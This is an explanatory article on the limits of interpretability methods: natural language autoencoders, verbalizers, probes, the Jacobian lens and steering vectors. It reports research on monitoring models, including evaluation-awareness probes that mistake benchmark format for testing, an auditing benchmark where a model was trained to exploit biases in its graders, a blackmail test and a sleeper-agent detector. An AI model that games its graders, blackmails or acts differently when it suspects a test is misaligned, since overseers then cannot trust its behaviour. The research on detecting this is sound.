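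Many descriptions may fit the same hidden state, whereas a fixed probe gives each state exactly one score. If a description with quite different claims would have fitted equally well, a good fit is no reason to believe the claims in the one we have. A single description may also fit many states, just as many states can have the same probe scores.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Both systems were natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

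- The verbalizer receives a hidden state h, in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of several short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and returns a vector ĥ. It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that h came from, with a learned linear step at the end.

They scale every state to length 1 first, so the method recovers only the state's direction.

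Untrained copies produce nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read short pieces of text and summarized the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the matching hidden states, and the reconstructor to predict the states from the summaries. Claude was given only the text, not the hidden states, so its summaries were guesses.

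Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer on descriptions it writes itself, with a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original state. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's language can drift, but the reward does not depend on whether a description is true.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

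FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state, so always guessing the average scores 0. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Because the formula squares the errors, an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means the reconstruction typically misses by 45% to 63% of the state's usual distance from the average.

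Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's states against the text that Opus had read. Haiku rated 64% of claims about themes as true, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, for example, a description got the subject right but named a source that the text didn't mention. These figures cover only claims about the input text, which can't be used in the same way to check claims about what the model suspected or planned.

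### How many states fit one description?

A high FVE limits how different the states behind one description can be. If two states have the same description, the reconstructor returns the same vector for both, and the best single vector for both is their midpoint. If every description covered two unrelated states, the FVE could not exceed 0.5, and with k unrelated states per description it could not exceed 1/k. So with an FVE of 0.7, states that share a description must usually have a lot in common.

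Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, measured this more directly in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. Chalnev described 1,000 hidden states from Qwen3-8B, turned each description back into a vector and found that the nearest of the 1,000 states was the original 95.7% of the time. But picking one of 1,000 candidates takes only about 10 bits of information, and states from randomly chosen texts are easier to tell apart than states from texts that differ in one important word.

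The same descriptions left out information that the states contained. Chalnev had GPT-5 answer yes/no questions about a text from the description of the text's last state, and compared the answers with those of a linear probe on the state itself.

| Question about the text | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 94% | 92% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 89% | 73% |
| Is it in a given language? | 99.5% | 51% |

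Adding texts in other languages to the training data raised the last figure to 79%, still far below the probe. In a test with arithmetic problems, none of 50 descriptions contained the correct two-digit answer, and most contained a number such as 5, 10 or 15 whatever the problem was. A linear probe on the same states identified the answer's first digit every time. Training a probe is therefore better when the question about a state is already known, while a description is more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

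### How many descriptions fit one state?

Suppose we change a trained autoencoder so that the verbalizer writes "cat" wherever it used to write "dog", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before it reads the description. The reconstructed vectors and the FVE stay exactly the same, but every description of a text about dogs is now wrong. Any other rewriting that the reconstructor can undo also leaves the FVE unchanged. Since all these versions get the same score, the descriptions' meaning has to come from something other than the score, mainly the warm start.

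Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in some early runs without a warm start, where the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. They added the warm start for this reason.

To test whether the finished autoencoders had developed a hidden code, the researchers reworded the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Many wordings of the same content therefore work nearly as well, which is harmless, and the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. These tests don't show that the content is true, because rewording a false claim leaves it false.

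### An autoencoder that learned from false descriptions

The August 2026 experiment tested how much the warm start matters. The researchers used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the mildest version, the researchers ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. They suggest this happened because descriptions could have at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

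They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be hard to remove. For example, Claude compared a list of retailers to Carthage's merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of the descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, only two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither admiringly, and one of those was about Carthage College.

For the main test, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the art came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions of 1,000 new texts and gave partial credit to those that were partly true.

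| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE from the verbalizer's descriptions, at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims rated true, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims rated true, at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap in FVE, but the descriptions from the autoencoder that started from false summaries still contained almost no true claims. The gap in truth narrowed mainly because the normal autoencoder's descriptions became less accurate. Useless additions such as the Carthage sentence disappeared because they took up space, but a false claim can stay if it helps the reconstructor as much as a true one would.

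The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true statements. The last paragraph of a description usually concerns the final token of the text, and Claude almost always quoted that token correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. Earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

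The other explanation is that the false statements follow a pattern. If Claude tends to make up the same kind of falsehood about similar texts, the reconstructor can learn what each kind of falsehood indicates, as with the swapped dogs and cats. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

A quick follow-up tried a third kind of warm start, in which the verbalizer learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It also ended at 0.67, the same as a new control. Its descriptions were invented passages with roughly the right theme or tone, often ending in the right token. When the reconstructor was given the real last 64 tokens after the warm start, it reached 0.81. Copying the end of the prompt would therefore have scored higher than any of the trained descriptions, although a researcher would learn nothing new from it.

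These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. An AI judged the claims, and it could only compare them with the text, not with the model's computation. The low rates of true claims may not carry over to larger models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The two studies used different judges and texts, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. But these limits don't affect the main result, because one pair of autoencoders with similar scores and very different descriptions is enough to show that FVE doesn't measure truth.

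The two autoencoders had separate reconstructors, each of which had learned the patterns of its own verbalizer, so the comparison doesn't show that one reconstructor would work with both kinds of description. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, studied a single autoencoder, which Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the specific claims in its descriptions affected the reconstruction. The rest could be true or false without changing the score, so many conflicting descriptions of the same state can score equally well with one reconstructor.

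Sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state with a list of features instead of a sentence, have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test with known features, they explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

### What the developers' evidence supports

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on FVE alone, and some of their other tests help rule out alternative descriptions. They also advise readers to trust themes more than individual claims.

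The most relevant test edits a description and observes what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrot". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state:

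h + α·(ĥ_edited − ĥ_original)

Here α sets the strength of the change. About half the attempts worked, with the model ending the couplet with "mouse" or "house". If the description were in a code where "rabbit" stood for something else, the edit would have had a different effect, so the test supports the ordinary meaning of the edited words. It doesn't support the rest of the description, which included quotations that weren't in the prompt.

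In a second test, they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that secretly rewarded even numbers. The model then followed the user's request for an odd number more often than after a random change of state. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely. However, Opus's behaviour on this prompt depended on small details, and the experiment did not replicate through the public API.

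Independent methods also confirmed some themes in the descriptions. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In another case, Opus reported the correct result of a calculation, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and an analysis of its internal features supported this. A false description would be unlikely to lead to such findings by chance, but these selected cases don't show how often a description would have misled the investigators.

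Repetition is weaker evidence. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more often true, but a verbalizer can repeat the same mistake at every token, as the one trained on the Carthage sentence did after its warm start. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

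In six evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's states, and more of the descriptions mentioned testing. When they subtracted the vector, fewer did. More realistic prompts also tended to reduce these mentions. The descriptions therefore respond to the state, at least on this theme, but the rates are useful only for comparisons. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than Claude's own written reasoning did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

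The auditing benchmark measures how useful the descriptions are. An AI auditor had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in every recipe. The model's developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed supposed biases in the systems that grade AI models, and had then taught it to exploit those biases. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

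This result is little evidence of whether a description is the only one that fits a particular state. The verbalizer began as a copy of the odd model, so it had learned about the Oxford study too. When a description mentioned the study, the information could have come from the state or from the verbalizer's own weights. The source matters to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment, but not to an auditor, because both belong to the same model. Descriptions from autoencoders for a later layer often mentioned individual biases of the grading systems but didn't mention those biases as a general phenomenon, which suggests that the state mattered.

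### The state or the verbalizer's own knowledge?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested where verbalizers get their answers. Information is privileged if we can get it from a model's hidden states but not by simply prompting the model. They studied two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, not natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state into another prompt without any training. LIT trains a verbalizer to answer questions from the states at all token positions in a layer.

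They began with questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. As a control, they gave the same model the original text instead of the hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B, the control and LIT were both right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes 38%. For Ministral-8B, the control was right 68% of the time, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has found anything beyond the text.

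They also used an inverter to recover the input text from the hidden states, then answered the questions from the recovered text alone. For Llama, this averaged 64%, the same as LIT. A verbalizer could therefore match LIT by working out the prompt and answering from general knowledge. Chalnev warns that the same problem arises with arithmetic, where a verbalizer that can identify the problem may solve it itself and report a result that the state didn't contain.

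To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the target model, whose states they were reading, on these facts. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers then matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target model had learned. With made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six questions.

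They then trained the verbalizer on made-up facts as well. The table averages the share of correct answers over the six attributes.

| Target model knows the facts | Verbalizer knows the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 24% |
| No | Yes | 37% | 27% |

The verbalizer did no worse when the target model had never learned the facts. A faithful verbalizer would have scored about zero in the last row, apart from lucky guesses. Guessing accounts for some of the score, since the last two rows allow at most ten answers per attribute. Patchscopes also produces one answer per layer and counts as right if any is correct.

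The first two rows are limited evidence, because the target model's states may have contained little readable information about these facts. A linear probe on those states averaged only 25% in the second row's setting. The last row doesn't have this weakness, because it shows verbalizers attributing knowledge to a model that didn't have it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a related problem in studies that ask models to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Such labels can be easy to guess from the text. Simple classifiers that used only the input tokens' embeddings predicted them about as well as the models did, or better. When the researchers trained the probe that produces the labels on randomly shuffled data, so that the labels no longer followed the text's meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

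Other results are more favourable to verbalizers. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes verbalizers that answer questions about hidden states and can uncover knowledge that the target model gained in further training, such as a secret word it was trained to hint at but not say. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also finds evidence that a model trained to explain itself benefits from access to its own internals. Li and colleagues tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on factual questions, so their results don't show that every verbalizer relies on its own knowledge. Their results still mean that each new verbalizer needs a control that gets only the text and a test on facts the verbalizer hasn't learned.

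### A fixed readout: the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, a July 2026 method from Anthropic, lists the words that a hidden state makes more likely. It doesn't use a second language model, and it always gives the same list for the same state.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how to compute it. Suppose we change the state at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final state at that position and at every later one. A matrix called the Jacobian records how strongly each number in the final state responds to each number in the earlier one. The lens averages this matrix over positions and about 1,000 prompts:

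J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

It then treats J_ℓh as if it were a final state, normalises it and multiplies it by the output matrix W:

lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J_ℓh))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that applies the output matrix directly to earlier layers. It works well near the end of the model but much less well in earlier layers, where the model uses different coordinates.

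Averaging removes prompt-specific effects, which can hide information. Suppose a step in some direction raises the logit for "spider" by 2 in half of all prompts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens misses that direction even though the model uses it in every prompt.

If J_ℓ is invertible and the output vectors span the space, the full list of scores determines everything about the state except its length, by the same argument as for logprobs. But in practice people read only the top few words, and a huge range of states can share those.

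The other kind of non-uniqueness returns when we write the state as a sum of word vectors, because the vocabulary has more words than the state has dimensions, and so infinitely many combinations give the same vector. The developers therefore allow only positive amounts of a limited number of words, usually no more than 25, and look for the combination closest to the state. The part of the state captured this way never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

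A small part of a hidden state's variance can still strongly affect a model's answer. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item in a category, such as sports, and then named it. The developers split the vector for each concept into the part that the lens can express, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. They then swapped one concept for another in each part separately, using changes of equal size. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the part the lens can express, but in only 5% when they swapped the rest. An autoencoder that explains 70% of the variance (an FVE of 0.7) leaves 30% unexplained, which could include everything the lens can read.

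The basic lens also misses any concept that has no single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The concepts it can show depend on the model's vocabulary. When researchers applied it to Qwen 3.6 27B, Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences, such as single lines of poetry. English has no single token for that phrase, so the lens could not have shown it in the same way in a model with a purely English vocabulary.

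Critics also question what the swaps prove. Suppose we replace "France" with "China" inside a model that is about to name a capital, and the answer changes from Paris to Beijing. The model may have used "France" as a step in its reasoning, or the vectors for "France" and "Paris" may be similar enough that changing one also changes the other. The developers reply that, in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate word changed the answer more often than swapping the answer itself, which we wouldn't expect if the vectors were just similar. In the reproduction on Qwen, however, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the objection may still hold there.

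Another worry is that such a crude average will often produce misleading words. One test used the lens to detect when Qwen2.5-7B was secretly following a hint. On control examples with no hidden behaviour, the lens did no better than chance, so it wasn't detecting a pattern that didn't exist. On real examples it scored 0.75, against 0.69 for a method that only counted words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance, so the test didn't establish that the lens reveals more than a reader could learn from the text.

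## What can be concluded when other states or explanations fit equally well?

When several states or explanations fit the evidence equally well, we can conclude only what they all have in common. That is often enough to build a useful detector, but not to claim what the model thinks. In a March 2026 experiment, a probe meant to detect tests also flagged 94.5% of ordinary user requests after a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format. The probe's training data had fit "this is a test" and "this looks like a benchmark" equally well.

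### Why decodability alone says little

Different prompts almost never share a hidden state, so some function maps each state back to its prompt. Any property of the prompt can therefore be decoded from the state, such as whether the prompt mentions a river, how many vowels it has, or whether a number in it is prime, although the decoder may be extremely complicated.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express this with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If T is a property such as a word's part of speech, S is the sentence and R is its list of hidden states, then

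I(T; R) = I(T; S)

A model's internal states can't contain more information about a property of a sentence than the sentence itself does, because processing the sentence adds none. They can't contain less either if every sentence has its own states. Pimentel and colleagues made this argument about BERT, an early language model, but it applies equally to an untrained network with random weights.

The argument also applies to the model's own computations. With fixed weights, anything a late layer computes is a function of the prompt, so some decoder can extract it from an early layer before the model has computed it. Decoding a suspicion from layer 10 therefore doesn't show that the model has formed one by then.

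Pimentel and colleagues conclude that measuring information calls for the most accurate probe available, however large. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a probe flexible enough to compute anything can produce a positive result by itself. Both are right, but about different questions. We know the total information without running an experiment. An experiment is therefore useful mainly for finding out how easily the information can be extracted, which requires limiting the probe.

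Comparisons with a simpler input are also useful. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's states with the identity of the word alone in eleven languages. The states gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. For grammatical relations between words, they gave a higher estimate in every language tested, but by at most 12%.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

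Using only linear probes doesn't help if we look only at their training examples. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings a flat boundary can produce, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation.

Let C(p, N) be the number of ways to give p points in N dimensions one of two labels so that a flat boundary through the origin separates them. Now add another point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so

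C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

Starting from a single point, which has two possible labels, this gives

C(p, N) = 2·[(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

If p is at most N, the sum equals 2ᵖ, which is every possible labelling.

A probe with an offset on d numbers is equivalent to a probe without one on d + 1 numbers, because we can append a 1 to every state and treat the offset as the weight on that 1. It can therefore fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position. In a plane, for example, a line can separate any labelling of three points that don't lie on one line. For the four corners of a square, a line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings, but not the two where only opposite corners share a label.

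For a state of 4,096 numbers, the formula gives these shares:

| Labelled examples | Share of all labellings that some linear probe fits perfectly |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% |
| 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |
| 9,000 | Less than one in 10¹⁶ |

With 4,000 examples, the probe could have fitted random labels perfectly, so its perfect accuracy on the training set is no evidence about the model's internal state.

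The fitted probe isn't unique either. The 4,000 training states span at most 4,000 dimensions, which leaves at least 96 directions at right angles to all of them. Adding any vector in those directions to the probe's weights leaves every training score unchanged but can change the scores of new states.

### Held-out examples and controls

A probe trained on labels assigned by coip flip gets about half of new examples right. If a probe instead gets 90 out of 100 right, luck is practically ruled out, because the probability of guessing that many correctly is less than one in 10¹⁶. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that the probe found a real pattern, but it doesn't show which one.

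*Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for one common shortcut, memorising words. The control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points.

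Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on the language model ELMo were not selective. Linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were much more selective.

Other shortcuts need different controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC (the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama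 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Another useful control is a classifier that uses only surface features. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a probe predicted with 97% accuracy whether a model would follow the user or the system prompt when the two conflicted. Accuracy was about 50% with shuffled labels but about 80% with surface features alone, so the relevant gain was the 17 points over surface features, not the 47 over shuffled labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires both controls for probes that compare two sets of texts. It also notes that a failed linear probe is only weak evidence that information is missing, because the information may be encoded nonlinearly.

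Random networks provide a further control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis methods found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the methods made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper looks for similar false findings in language models by comparing probes on trained networks with probes on 100 networks with random weights:

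- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- For the locations of places, the token embeddings of Pythia-160M already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end.

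The sentiment probe gives little evidence that training taught BERT to represent sentiment, because words such as "awful" reveal most of the sentiment and random layers preserve those words. The result also doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment.

### Several directions with the same accuracy

*Dead Salmons* argues that the evidence often doesn't single out one explanation, and that better statistics can't solve this deeper problem. For probes, the paper calls this underspecification, meaning that many different predictors fit the same data.

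Suppose a model's internal state includes two numbers, x for "written like a benchmark" and y for "part of a test". If x and y are equal in every training example, probes that weight them (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) give identical scores on those examples. Held-out examples from the same source can't separate these probes. Separating them requires an example where x and y differ, such as an ordinary request written like a benchmark.

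In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. She trained a second probe on the same data plus casual texts labelled as tests and ordinary requests in benchmark format. The table shows how often each probe classified its input as a test.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
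|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual texts labelled as tests | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary requests | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned the format. The second probe is harder to interpret because its casual "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and it was evaluated on examples from the same four sources as its training examples. It may have learned to recognise those sources rather than the idea of being tested.

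Carefully matched prompts reduce this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts for its own probe. The prompts in each pair had the same style, length and topic, and differed only in whether the wording suggested a test. But Noël (2026) found in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that the choice of wording matters too. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks into each. For each pair, Noël subtracted the average state for ordinary use from the average state for a test to get a direction.

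Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings, the average cosine was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The choice of wording also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of tests. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score was positive for 21 pairs of wordings and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Four models is a small sample, but the trend for a given wording was similar in separate halves of the test items. Noël concludes that models may well represent being tested, but that a direction from a single pair of wordings is a poor way to compare them.

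The direction can also depend on the training run. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that several probes on a maze-solving model reached 78% to 85% accuracy, but their directions changed from one random seed to another.

Sometimes the evidence identifies a subspace but not its axes. Suppose a model represents praise in a plane, with coordinates u for praise of a film's plot and v for praise of its acting. The coordinates u + v and u − v describe the same plane equally well, but neither measures praise of plot or acting alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that probes trained on different datasets may each find a different direction in such a subspace, and that each direction is a valid but incomplete view of the concept.

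### Decodable but unused

Suppose x and y are still equal in every training example, but the later layers use only x. A probe that reads y predicts the model's behaviour perfectly. Yet changing y while leaving x alone has no effect on the model's behaviour, and we couldn't have predicted this from the probe's accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which distinguishes three kinds of question. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

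| Kind of evidence | What it can show about refusal |
|---|---|
| Association | A probe can predict refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Changing the state here changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | For this particular prompt, the change would have made the model refuse |

Joshi and colleagues also checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than the method supports, such as a claim that a layer "encodes" a concept when the evidence is a probe. The count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes". They attribute the gap between claims and evidence to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

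### How often does an explanation change?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured how much an explanation depends on the analyst's choices. It studied circuits, small sets of connections inside a network that supposedly account for one behaviour. The model was GPT-2 Small, and the task was to complete sentences with the right person's name.

Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and used a fixed rule to turn each resulting circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour takes place and how many components it involves. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two chosen at random from those gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of statements) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28%) attributed it to late layers. The median pair of circuits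 shared only 4% of its connections.

Using the same evaluation metric throughout lowered the rate of disagreement to 59.4%. Comparing only circuits of equal size, and asking only whether the behaviour took place in early, middle or late layers, lowered it to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the method does better than chance, but two analysts still can't rely on getting the same answer.

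Each of these circuits had to pass a threshold on its own metric, so they did not all fit equally well by a common standard. Almost everything passed on one metric, which supplied more than half of the statements. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from poor circuits rather than from equally good alternatives. The circuits also behaved differently, so they were not all versions of one mechanism. The study covers one small model and one task.

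### Do steering vectors have a unique direction?

Steering might seem to settle which direction is the right one, because it changes the model's behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that it doesn't. For small changes, adding a vector v with strength α to the state changes the logits by about

α·J·v

where J is the Jacobian from the state to the logits. If J·v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Behaviour alone can't tell us which of the two represents, say, politeness.

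The proof holds only for small changes and only if J has a nontrivial null space. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. To go undetected in every test, v₀ must lie in the null space of J for every prompt tested.

The experiments covered five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the output by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the paper treats anything below 0.2 as negligible. Two methods of finding a sentiment vector in Llama gave directions with a cosine of −0.54, but the outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

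A small difference between the effects of two steering vectors is convincing evidence that they are equivalent only if both clearly change the output compared with no steering, because two vectors that do nothing also look equivalent. Random vectors are also a weak test, because a short random vector in thousands of dimensions rarely has much effect. The evidence does support the modest conclusion that successful steering with a vector doesn't show that its exact direction is special.

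### When non-uniqueness does no harm

Many uses of interpretability don't need a unique explanation. The sleeper-agent detector worked with a single score. The face-recognition attacks got past the system with embeddings about 50 degrees from the true ones. If all the explanations that fit make the same prediction, we can rely on it without choosing among them.

Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic school, represented by Neel Nanda and colleagues, that judges methods by how well they do on carefully chosen practical tasks. They object that success on such a task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. They also suggest that how precisely the state must be identified should depend on the use. For a yes/no classifier, knowing the state up to an invertible linear map is enough. Steering may need only the right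 subspace, while editing a single fact requires individual features.

The benchmark-format probe works well as a filter for benchmark questions, but it would fail as a monitor for suspicious models if users often paste in multiple-choice questions, because the two explanations then make different predictions. Someone who knows that both explanations fit can anticipate this failure before using the probe.

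Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. This helps when one candidate is clearly simpler, but *Dead Salmons* gives an example where it can't help.

### What interventions add

In that example, a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B. It outputs 1 if either node is 1. One explanation is that the network relies on A alone, another is that it relies on B alone, and a third is that it relies on both. The table shows the output each explanation predicts.

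| Test | Actual output | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, "only A", "only B" and "both" all fit the observations perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation would wrongly rule out "both" and leave a tie between the other two, which are equally simple. Switching off A while the input is 1 leaves the output at 1, because B is enough to produce it. That rules out "only A" but fits both remaining explanations, so a researcher who stopped there might wrongly conclude that A does nothing. *Dead Salmons* uses the term overdetermination for cases like this, where several causes are each sufficient. Setting each node to 1 in turn while the input is 0 identifies the correct explanation.

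More tests can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but not enlarge it. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the remaining explanations. *Dead Salmons* also cites work in which changing part of a state produced the expected change in output by activating a different pathway from the one the researchers had in mind.

Deleting a direction has a similar weakness, which *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". If x and y are copies and we delete x, the model may still use y. Training a new probe after the deletion shows whether the information is still available.

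When a change to a model is fully specified, we can make the change and run the same prompt again. Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable in practice therefore seems too pessimistic for these cases. The difficulty is in specifying the change. "If the model had not suspected a test" doesn't specify which vector should replace the original, and different choices can give different answers.

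### Testing a claimed reconstruction

A researcher who claims to have reconstructed a state from readouts can check the claim in six steps:

1. **State the candidate set.** Say which states were considered possible, which prompts produced them and how large the readout errors are. A conclusion that is right for ordinary prompts may be wrong for an attacker's.
2. **Inspect the singular values.** Stack the probe vectors, scaled to length 1, and compute the singular values. Divide the readout error by each one. Where the result is larger than the normal variation of the states, the readouts say almost nothing about that direction.
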